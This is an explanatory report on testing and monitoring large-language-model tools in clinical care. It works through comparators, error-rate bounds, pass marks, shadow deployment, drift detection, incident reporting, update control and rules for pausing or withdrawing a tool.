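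This choice alone can decide whether a product is judged fit for use. Suppose the example tool flags 80% (an invented figure) of the serious errors in a set of draft plans.

| Comparator | Serious errors flagged | Verdict on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect answer | 100% | Worse |
| A specialist panel with plenty of time | 92% | Worse |
| The median primary-care doctor, asked to check the plan | 70% | Better |
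| The interaction table the clinic already has | 45% | Better |

The result can change again if the test includes the clinician. Suppose clinicians act on 80% of the table's alerts but only 40% of the tool's, because the tool shows so many. They would then correct 36% of the errors with the table and 32% with the tool, so a clinic that replaced the table with the tool would be worse off. The FDA recognises that it may be necessary to measure how the clinician and the software perform together.

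Perfection is an unreasonable standard for most advice, since no doctor meets it, but it is appropriate for a short list of errors that the product must never make. For other cases, a specialist panel can supply reliable correct answers when its members agree. Cases that divide the panel may have no correct answer to score against, but excluding them makes the test easier than clinical practice. Requiring the software only to match the median clinician would leave patients of better-than-median doctors worse off if it replaced those doctors' judgement.

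For a clinic deciding whether to buy a product, the most useful comparator is the care its patients would otherwise get, because that is the actual alternative. But a poor product can pass this comparison if the alternative is worse. Even the weakest system on NOHARM was safer than doing nothing, so it would pass wherever patients would otherwise get no care, even though much safer systems were available. A clinic should therefore also compare the product with others it could buy, and set a fixed limit on severe errors.

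### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a tester runs a product on *n* independent cases and finds no severe errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 clean cases.

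The bound applies only to the kind of case tested. If all 300 cases are notes with a planted interaction, the tester has shown that the tool misses at most 1% of such notes. In the earlier example, one visit in 2,000 involves a dangerous interaction, so the tool would miss at most one in every 200,000 visits. Showing this with randomly chosen visits would take about 600,000 visits. Testing with planted errors therefore takes far less work, provided they are about as hard to spot as real ones.

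Insisting on a perfect result can also reject good products. A tool with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 is ten times safer than a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. A larger test that allows an error or two is fairer and proves just as much:

| Severe errors allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that the 1-in-10,000 tool passes |
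|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The maker has to choose one of these rows before testing. If it plans for 3,000 cases, finds an error and then extends the test to 4,740, it has given itself two chances to pass.

### Why 1,100 cases can be worth 183

All of this assumes independent cases, but many test sets contain several versions of the same case. NOHARM has 100 cases and ten variants of each, for a total of 1,100. A product that handles the first version of a case correctly will probably handle the others correctly, so each extra version adds less information than a new patient would.

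Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if a failure on one version reveals nothing about the others, and 1 if all the versions of a case succeed or fail together. With *m* versions of each case and *N* test items overall, the effective number of independent cases is

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

For 1,100 items in 11 versions each, with a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.5), or about 183. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

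| Correlation between versions | Effective number of cases | Upper bound after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 550 | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 183 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Writing more variants soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million versions of the same 100 cases would give no more information than 200 independent cases. The same applies to running one note many times. In the radiology study by Wind and colleagues, models usually repeated their high-risk errors, which suggests a high correlation between runs.

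The calculation is approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of a rare event. The correlation also can't be estimated from a test with no failures. The maker can estimate it from an earlier version that did fail, or assume full correlation and count only the 100 original cases. Variants are still worth testing because they reveal weaknesses, such as a failure to recognise "her blood thinner", but they shouldn't count as new patients in the safety case.

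### Setting the pass mark

A maker can derive its pass mark from the harm it is willing to accept. In the earlier example, clinics see 100,000 patients a year, 50 of them have a dangerous interaction in the draft plan, and one missed interaction in ten leads to a serious bleed. If the tool misses a share *m* of these interactions, the clinics can expect 5*m* bleeds a year. To keep bleeds to one in ten years, *m* must be no more than 2%. To show this, the maker needs to test the tool on about 150 independent interactions without a miss. Missed cancers and wrong insulin doses would need separate pass marks and separate test cases.

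Even a pass mark fixed in advance gives little protection if the maker can keep testing new versions. If ten versions of a tool are all unacceptable, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A maker that has tuned its product on a test set therefore needs new cases for the final test.

If the pass mark is relative to a comparator, the maker can use a non-inferiority test. It chooses a margin, the largest disadvantage it would tolerate, and then has to show that the tool is worse by no more than that. Suppose the margin is five percentage points, the comparator misses 20% of serious errors and the tool misses 21%. With 400 cases in each group, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 6.6 points, so the tool fails. With 1,600 cases and the same miss rates, it is 3.8 points, so the tool passes.

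This requirement is stricter than finding "no significant difference", which any product can achieve if the study is small enough. In the Penda trial, the estimate's upper limit was one extra treatment failure per 1,000 patients, so the tool would have met a margin of two per 1,000 if the researchers had chosen that margin in advance. The result for deaths and hospital admissions was too uncertain to meet any sensible margin.

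Small margins can also add up. If each new version only has to come within two points of the previous one, the product could be ten points worse after five updates without failing a test. Comparing every version with the same reference prevents this.

### Testing where the tool will be used

Many AI devices sold in the United States have been tested mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, according to Medical Device Network, and the FDA has noted that such tests are not designed to predict how a device behaves in live settings. A clinic that adopts a tool can supply some of the missing evidence, but it has far fewer cases than the maker, so it needs to choose questions it can answer with only a few.

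A set of 30 notes with planted errors, written in the clinic's own style and with its usual abbreviations, is a good start. If the tool missed 10% of this clinic's dangerous notes, the test would have a 96% chance of catching at least one miss, so 30 clean results would show only that the tool probably misses no more than about 10%. That is too weak to confirm the maker's figures, but the test can reveal a serious local problem. The clinic should investigate even a single miss.

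A shadow deployment can follow, in which a clinic with 5,000 visits a year would run the tool on about 400 live plans in a month. That is too few to reveal much about misses, but enough to estimate how often the tool would interrupt clinicians. If it gives false warnings on 12% of these plans, the true rate is probably between 9% and 15%. The clinic could also use the logs to measure how long warnings take at busy hours, how often the medication list is missing, and how many plans clinicians change after the tool has checked them.

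Larger hospitals can learn more about misses by running their existing interaction table on the same visits. A pharmacist can then review each interaction that the table flags and the tool doesn't, since it may be a miss. Errors that both miss will stay hidden unless clinicians also check a sample of the plans that had no warnings.

Before the study starts, the clinic has to decide what to do if the hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger. In the first Penda study, the tool gave red alerts for a young adult who died, but the alerts were hidden. The clinic could have a nurse or pharmacist outside the care team read the most severe warnings within the hour and phone the clinician if a warning looks correct. This slightly changes the care under study, but the clinic can still count the tool's original output.

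New York University and similar academic centres already examine AI tools closely, the ethicist Kellie Owens told MedTech Dive. A practice with three doctors can't do that. It could use a test kit from the tool's maker, provided the practice writes some of the test notes itself, or share the testing with neighbouring clinics that use the same record system. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow testing gives reliable enough evidence to support a product's review, and clinics could use those examples too.

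### Does a doctor's exam suit a machine?

Exams work for doctors partly because a person who has one ability usually has related ones. A graduate who can explain how warfarin works will almost certainly recognise it under another name, and has also spent years treating patients under supervision. A model may explain the drug correctly but fail to recognise it under another name. Licensing-exam scores had no significant correlation with safety in the earlier NOHARM results, and models that passed exams still elaborated on made-up diseases they were given.

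The FDA's proposal partly addresses this objection. Only one of the ten elements is mainly about clinical knowledge, and the one on robustness tests for failures typical of models, such as giving a different answer when a question is reworded. But examiners know from long experience how a doctor's exam performance relates to later practice, and nobody has comparable experience with LLMs. Until makers can show that benchmark results predict errors in clinics, products whose mistakes could kill should need more clinical confirmation than the comparison with doctors suggests.

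Unlike an individual doctor, a product can repeat one mistake in every clinic. Its errors may therefore all fall on one kind of patient, and an average score can hide this. A maker should report results for each type of patient and error as well as the overall rate. One advantage of a product is that a single correction can reach every clinic, whereas retraining 1,000 doctors takes years.

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. The new names could cause confusion when a maker adds an LLM to a device that already has conventional test records. The FDA could avoid this by keeping the old names and using the ten elements as a list of what to test, since the general duty to verify software does not specify tests with hidden instructions or long conversations.

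Lenz also points out that pass marks should follow from a product's design requirements, but that the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for software whose output varies. A maker could start writing them from the hazard log, as in the calculation that led from one bleed in ten years to a 2% miss rate. This works for hazards the team has identified and can count, but it is much harder for a requirement such as "communicates clearly".

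The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. The task-specific tests it prefers may be close to the FDA's approach, whose elements would have to fit the intended use. The wording still matters because buyers could assume that a product "found competent" at checking prescriptions is also competent at diagnosis.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts also question the FDA's legal authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, which in the United States is licensed mostly by state medical boards. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit within existing processes, but those for control after sale may need new powers. This matters because the FDA is also considering accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

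## What must be watched after deployment, and when should a system be withdrawn?

Evidence from before launch covers one version of a product, used by particular clinicians for particular patients. Any of these can change without a change in the product's name or approval.

### How an approval goes out of date

The FDA's discussion paper describes three ways a generative device can change, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring: the maker modifies it deliberately, the model evolves passively, or the foundation model's developer releases an update. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reports, for example, that GPT-4 changed its answers to 25.5% of the questions in a radiology exam when researchers repeated them several months later. Some of these changes were probably ordinary variation between runs.

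An update to a model can also break the software that uses it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small study of programming tasks, found that one Claude version wrapped its answers in extra data and others added explanations when instructed to return only code. If the example tool can only display warnings in a fixed format, a change like this could leave its screen blank, and the clinician would assume the plan was fine.

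Changes in a clinic can affect a tool's performance even if the software stays the same. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* lists clinical practice, patients, data, infrastructure and users' behaviour among the factors. A new guideline might reverse the advice on a drug. A clinic might take on a nursing home whose residents each take ten medicines, or its clinicians might write shorter notes because they expect the tool to ask for anything missing.

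*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that hospitals should monitor the general abilities that many LLM products share. It also argues that the usual assumption about conventional medical AI, that a model will get worse as patients come to differ from those in its training data, does not hold for LLMs. Under this approach, if a hospital found that its summarising tool confused current drugs with discontinued ones, it would check every other LLM tool that reads drug lists. This makes good use of one finding, but the hospital still has to monitor each product, because two products built on the same model can fail differently.

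### What each monitoring method misses

WSGR describes three monitoring methods from the FDA's paper: the maker could rerun its benchmark on a schedule and after any model change, have independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and check for drift against preset limits. Hospitals can also track how clinicians respond to the tool, use another model to check the tool's outputs, and collect incident reports and data on patients' health.

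*Rerunning the benchmark* can quickly reveal a change in the product. The maker has to keep adding recent notes to the test, because a fixed set of notes can't reveal a change in the clinic.

Overrides are easy to log, but the override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose clinicians override 25% of correct warnings and 80% of wrong ones. If the share of wrong warnings doubles from 4% to 8%, the override rate rises only from 27% to 29%. A falling rate could mean that the tool has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking. The rate also doesn't measure how often the tool fails to give a warning when it should.

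*A second model* can check every output. Suppose it flags 80% of unsafe outputs and 5% of safe ones. If 2% of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, it flags 650 outputs, of which 160 are unsafe. Clinicians who read 200 of the flagged outputs would find about 49 unsafe ones, compared with about four in a random 200, but the second model would miss 40 unsafe outputs.

The checking model can drift too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of models that grade essays and found that all five changed how severely the model graded, with the direction varying even within one model family. If a maker's checking model became more lenient, the product would appear to get safer without any change in its outputs. The maker can detect this by having the checking model regrade a fixed set of outputs that clinicians have already judged. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends audit logs,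 version tracking and periodic revalidation for these models. The FDA asks whether "supervisory agents" could help with monitoring and how to evaluate them.

*Patients' outcomes* matter most but are the slowest to reveal a problem. In the earlier made-up example, with 100,000 patients a year, missed interactions led to one serious bleed every two years. If the tool's miss rate doubled, there would be one a year, and it could take many years to distinguish that increase from chance.

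### Reading 200 outputs a month

Suppose reviewers read 200 randomly chosen outputs each month, and 2% of outputs are normally unsafe. They would find four on average, but the number varies by chance, so the maker sets an alarm at nine or more. The chance of finding exactly *k* unsafe outputs is

200! / (*k*! × (200 − *k*)!) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(200 − *k*)

Adding this up for every *k* from nine upwards gives a 2% chance of a false alarm each month, or about one every four years. If the unsafe rate doubles to 4%, reviewers find eight on average, and the chance of nine or more is only 41%. The chance of no alarm for three months in a row is then 21%.

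The maker could read more outputs or change how it selects them. Suppose a fifth of outputs concern high-risk patients, and 6% of these are unsafe, compared with 1% of the rest. The table assumes 10,000 outputs a month and a doubling of the unsafe rate in both groups. The last column gives the average number of additional unsafe outputs before the alarm sounds.

| Monthly sample | Alarm at | False alarm | Doubling caught in a given month | Extra unsafe outputs before alarm |
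|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random outputs | 9 | 2% | 41% | 490 |
| 800 random outputs | 25 | 2% | 92% | 220 |
| 200 high-risk outputs | 20 | 2% | 84% | 240 |

At three minutes per output, reviewing the larger sample takes 40 hours a month instead of ten. Reading only high-risk outputs brings most of the benefit without the extra hours, but it can't detect failures elsewhere. If the unsafe rate rose from 1% to 3.5% among ordinary outputs and stayed the same among high-risk ones, the overall rate would double, but the rate in the high-risk sample would not change. The maker should therefore keep part of the sample random.

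These figures are also valid only if reviewers recognise every unsafe output. If reviewers tire and start to miss half, their count will stay the same even if the true rate doubles. The maker can test for this by adding a few known unsafe outputs to the review sample.

A clinic with 5,000 visits a year has about 400 a month, so it would have to read half its outputs to get a monthly sample of 200. A manufacturer can combine data from many clinics. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's paper gives manufacturers responsibility for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, institutions and payers. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, advises institutions to compare a tool's performance in use with the vendor's figures.

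### What incident reports leave out

Clinicians and patients can report errors that no test or sample included, but many errors go unreported. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, point out that patients rarely know an AI tool was involved in their care, and that staff may not know either or may blame the error on something else.

Users may also report less once a tool becomes routine. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an LLM assistant at a European university hospital. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it over five months, but the volume of feedback fell. A hospital that receives few reports therefore can't conclude that its tool is safe.

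How an organisation describes an incident can hide AI's part in it. In 2025 a London patient without diabetes was invited to diabetic screening. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had produced a summary that falsely listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, and included a made-up hospital address. NHS officials called the incident a one-off human error. That may be right, since a person could have caught the false summary, but anyone searching the records for AI errors would miss a case filed only under human error.

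Joyce and colleagues suggest adding an AI flag to hospitals' existing incident-reporting systems and having an expert review each flagged report. A "thumbs down" button would let clinicians report a strange output without filling in a form. In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its national reporting network to AI errors and near misses (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to update its adverse-event reporting to capture problems such as unstable algorithms, according to 24x7 Magazine.

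Near misses can be very informative, but a count of injuries leaves them out. An account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, describes a nurse named Hart who refused to give a large volume of fluid after a hospital's AI system raised a sepsis alert. The patient had a dialysis catheter, and Hart feared that the fluid would end up in the patient's lungs. A physician intervened and ordered a different treatment. The account doesn't describe the system as an LLM, but staff could feel the same pressure from an LLM's warning.

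Error reports cannot give an error rate unless someone also counts how often the system is used. Ten reports might come from 1,000 visits or ten million, and an increase in reports may only mean that more people have learned how to report.

### Controlling updates

A maker's contract can fix the version of the foundation model, but the model may still change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an identical test on the same dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026. The researchers inferred a silent update. This is a single case, but the results differed consistently across eight runs in each month, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

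Innolitics has proposed nightly tests to catch such changes. Because an LLM's answers vary even when nothing has changed, the maker should run each note several times and compare how often the warning appears. If a warning normally appears in 19 of 20 runs, one missing warning means little, but ten call for an investigation.

Before a planned update, the maker should run both versions on the same notes. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift, the share of requests for which the outcome changes:

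*D* = (cases with a different outcome) / (all cases)

The outcome is a category, such as "warning", "no warning" or "could not check". Suppose 15 of 500 notes containing planted errors get a different outcome from the new version than from the old one, so *D* is 3%. In 11, the new version catches an error that the old one missed, and in the other four it omits a correct warning that the old one gave. The new version scores higher overall, but the maker still has to read the four notes, because one might involve warfarin. *D* doesn't change if the tool still warns about co-trimoxazole but now suggests a drug to which the patient is allergic. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content as well, and testing on fresh cases alongside the fixed set.

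The maker has to run the whole set because no one can reliably predict which cases an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), whose tests included programming tasks, found no single warning sign that worked for every update.

In the United States, a maker can agree on some changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Crowell & Moring notes that the maker has to submit the plan with its original application, so it needs to consider updates while still designing the product. A plan for the example tool might allow a newer version of the same model if it catches every severe error the old one caught without giving more false warnings. Extending the tool to children would need a new review. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering controls for generative devices ranging from a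 record in the maker's quality system to authorisation before each change.

Changes by the foundation model's developer are harder to plan for, because the device maker may not know about them. Covington reports that the FDA asks which contracts and technical controls would help device makers detect and respond to these updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the foundation model can affect what a device refuses to discuss and how it formats its output. For example, if a developer tightened its policy on opioids, the device might stop warning about dangerous opioid doses.

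The voluntary files on foundation models, which the FDA would hold in confidence, might not solve this problem. They would spare each product maker from supplying the same information about a model, but a maker could refer to a file without seeing its contents. A model developer's promise to give notice of updates would help a maker only if the developer notified it directly and early enough for it to retest the product.

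### Could monitoring replace evidence before approval?

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a pre-launch study covers only one model version and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before its first sale. Monitoring, it argues, continues through every update and finds failures nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest, because such companies are its clients, but it is right that a trial of an earlier version is weak evidence about the current one.

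The main objection to relying on monitoring after deployment is that patients bear the risk until someone notices a problem. In the worked example, if reviewers checked 200 random outputs a month, about 490 extra unsafe outputs would get through before the alarm. Monitoring may also be weaker than the maker promised. The ethicist Kellie Owens told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be", and Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report how their devices are changing. Lenz points out that US quality rules require new verification after a design change, but performance can drift without a design change.

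FDA guidance from 2019 provides a precedent for the trade, explaining when controls after sale can balance greater uncertainty beforehand. It covers full premarket approval, the De Novo route for new types of device, and humanitarian exemptions, but not the 510(k) route that UpDoc took. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to make this trade. According to the National Law Review, if the FDA requires data after approval and the results cast doubt on a device's safety, it can convene an advisory committee and may then require the company to withdraw the device.

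Whether monitoring can reasonably replace some of the evidence gathered before launch depends on how quickly it would reveal a failure and whether patients could recover. A missing urine culture is common and usually easy to put right, so monitoring could catch a rise in such errors before they did much harm. A missed warfarin interaction is rare and can kill, so the maker should still test the tool for this hazard before launch, using planted errors, which costs little compared with a trial. Monitoring could more reasonably replace part of the large, expensive study that would otherwise come next.

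### What happens to faulty tools in practice

There are few public accounts of clinical LLMs being corrected, restricted or withdrawn. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes one correction at a New York health system that uses AI to summarise hospital stays. After a study, NYU Langone linked every fact in the summaries to the original clinical note. The links make false statements easier to check, but they can't help a clinician notice what the summary leaves out.

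Utah's medical licensing board called for Doctronic's prescription pilot to be suspended, while the state's AI office said about three months into the pilot that nobody had reported any serious safety incidents. They could have narrowed their disagreement by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would be enough to stop the pilot.

The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* describes a lawsuit in which a former Mayo Clinic leader alleges that an AI tool with a 67% error rate got past the hospital's safeguards. This is only an allegation, and the figure means little unless we know what counted as an error.

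Hospitals also drop tools for reasons unrelated to safety. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health systems have abandoned AI tools because patients ignored them or because Epic, which supplies their electronic records, made them redundant. The number of withdrawn tools is therefore a poor measure of how many were unsafe.

### Rules for pausing, restricting and withdrawing

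An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority and the means to act on it. Some health systems now design the off switch before a tool's launch, according to Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*. Joyce and colleagues recommend naming the person who makes the final safety decisions for each tool, and preparing plans to pause, refine or decommission it in an emergency. The rules for the example tool might look like this:

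| Finding | Response | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| Testers reproduce a severe failure in one function | Turn off that function in every clinic the same day | The fix passes on new, reworded notes |
| The monthly review reaches its alarm level | Review 400 more outputs within a week, and pause the tool if they confirm the rise | The maker finds the cause and corrects it |
| The foundation model changes without notice | Pause the tool until the maker has retested it | The full set of tests passes |
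| Nobody has reviewed outputs for two months | Restrict the tool to low-risk warnings | Reviews resume and cover the gap |
| Severe risk remains above the limit after all practical controls | Withdraw the tool | A new safety case and a new decision |

The fourth rule matters because an unmonitored tool no longer has the protection that its approval assumed, even if nobody has seen it fail.

Turning a tool off can also harm patients. In the earlier example, 50 draft plans a year contain a dangerous interaction, and the tool misses five of them. Suppose a faulty update makes it miss 15. If the clinics turn it off without a replacement, none of the 50 plans gets a warning, and clinicians who have relied on the tool for years may catch fewer of the interactions than they used to. Switching to a conventional interaction table that catches nine in ten would leave only five plans without a warning.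 The clinics should therefore keep the table working and practise using it without the LLM.

They also have to tell clinicians immediately that the tool is off, so that nobody mistakes a missing warning for a clean check.

A maker that goes back to the previous version after a bad update has to test that version again. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studied models that judge search results, found that reverting a successful upgrade could lose more abilities than the upgrade had lost. The maker may also have rewritten its prompts for the newer model, or the developer may have retired the old one. A maker that wants to be able to go back should keep the old model, prompts and documents together as one tested package, and confirm in its contract how long the developer will keep the model available.
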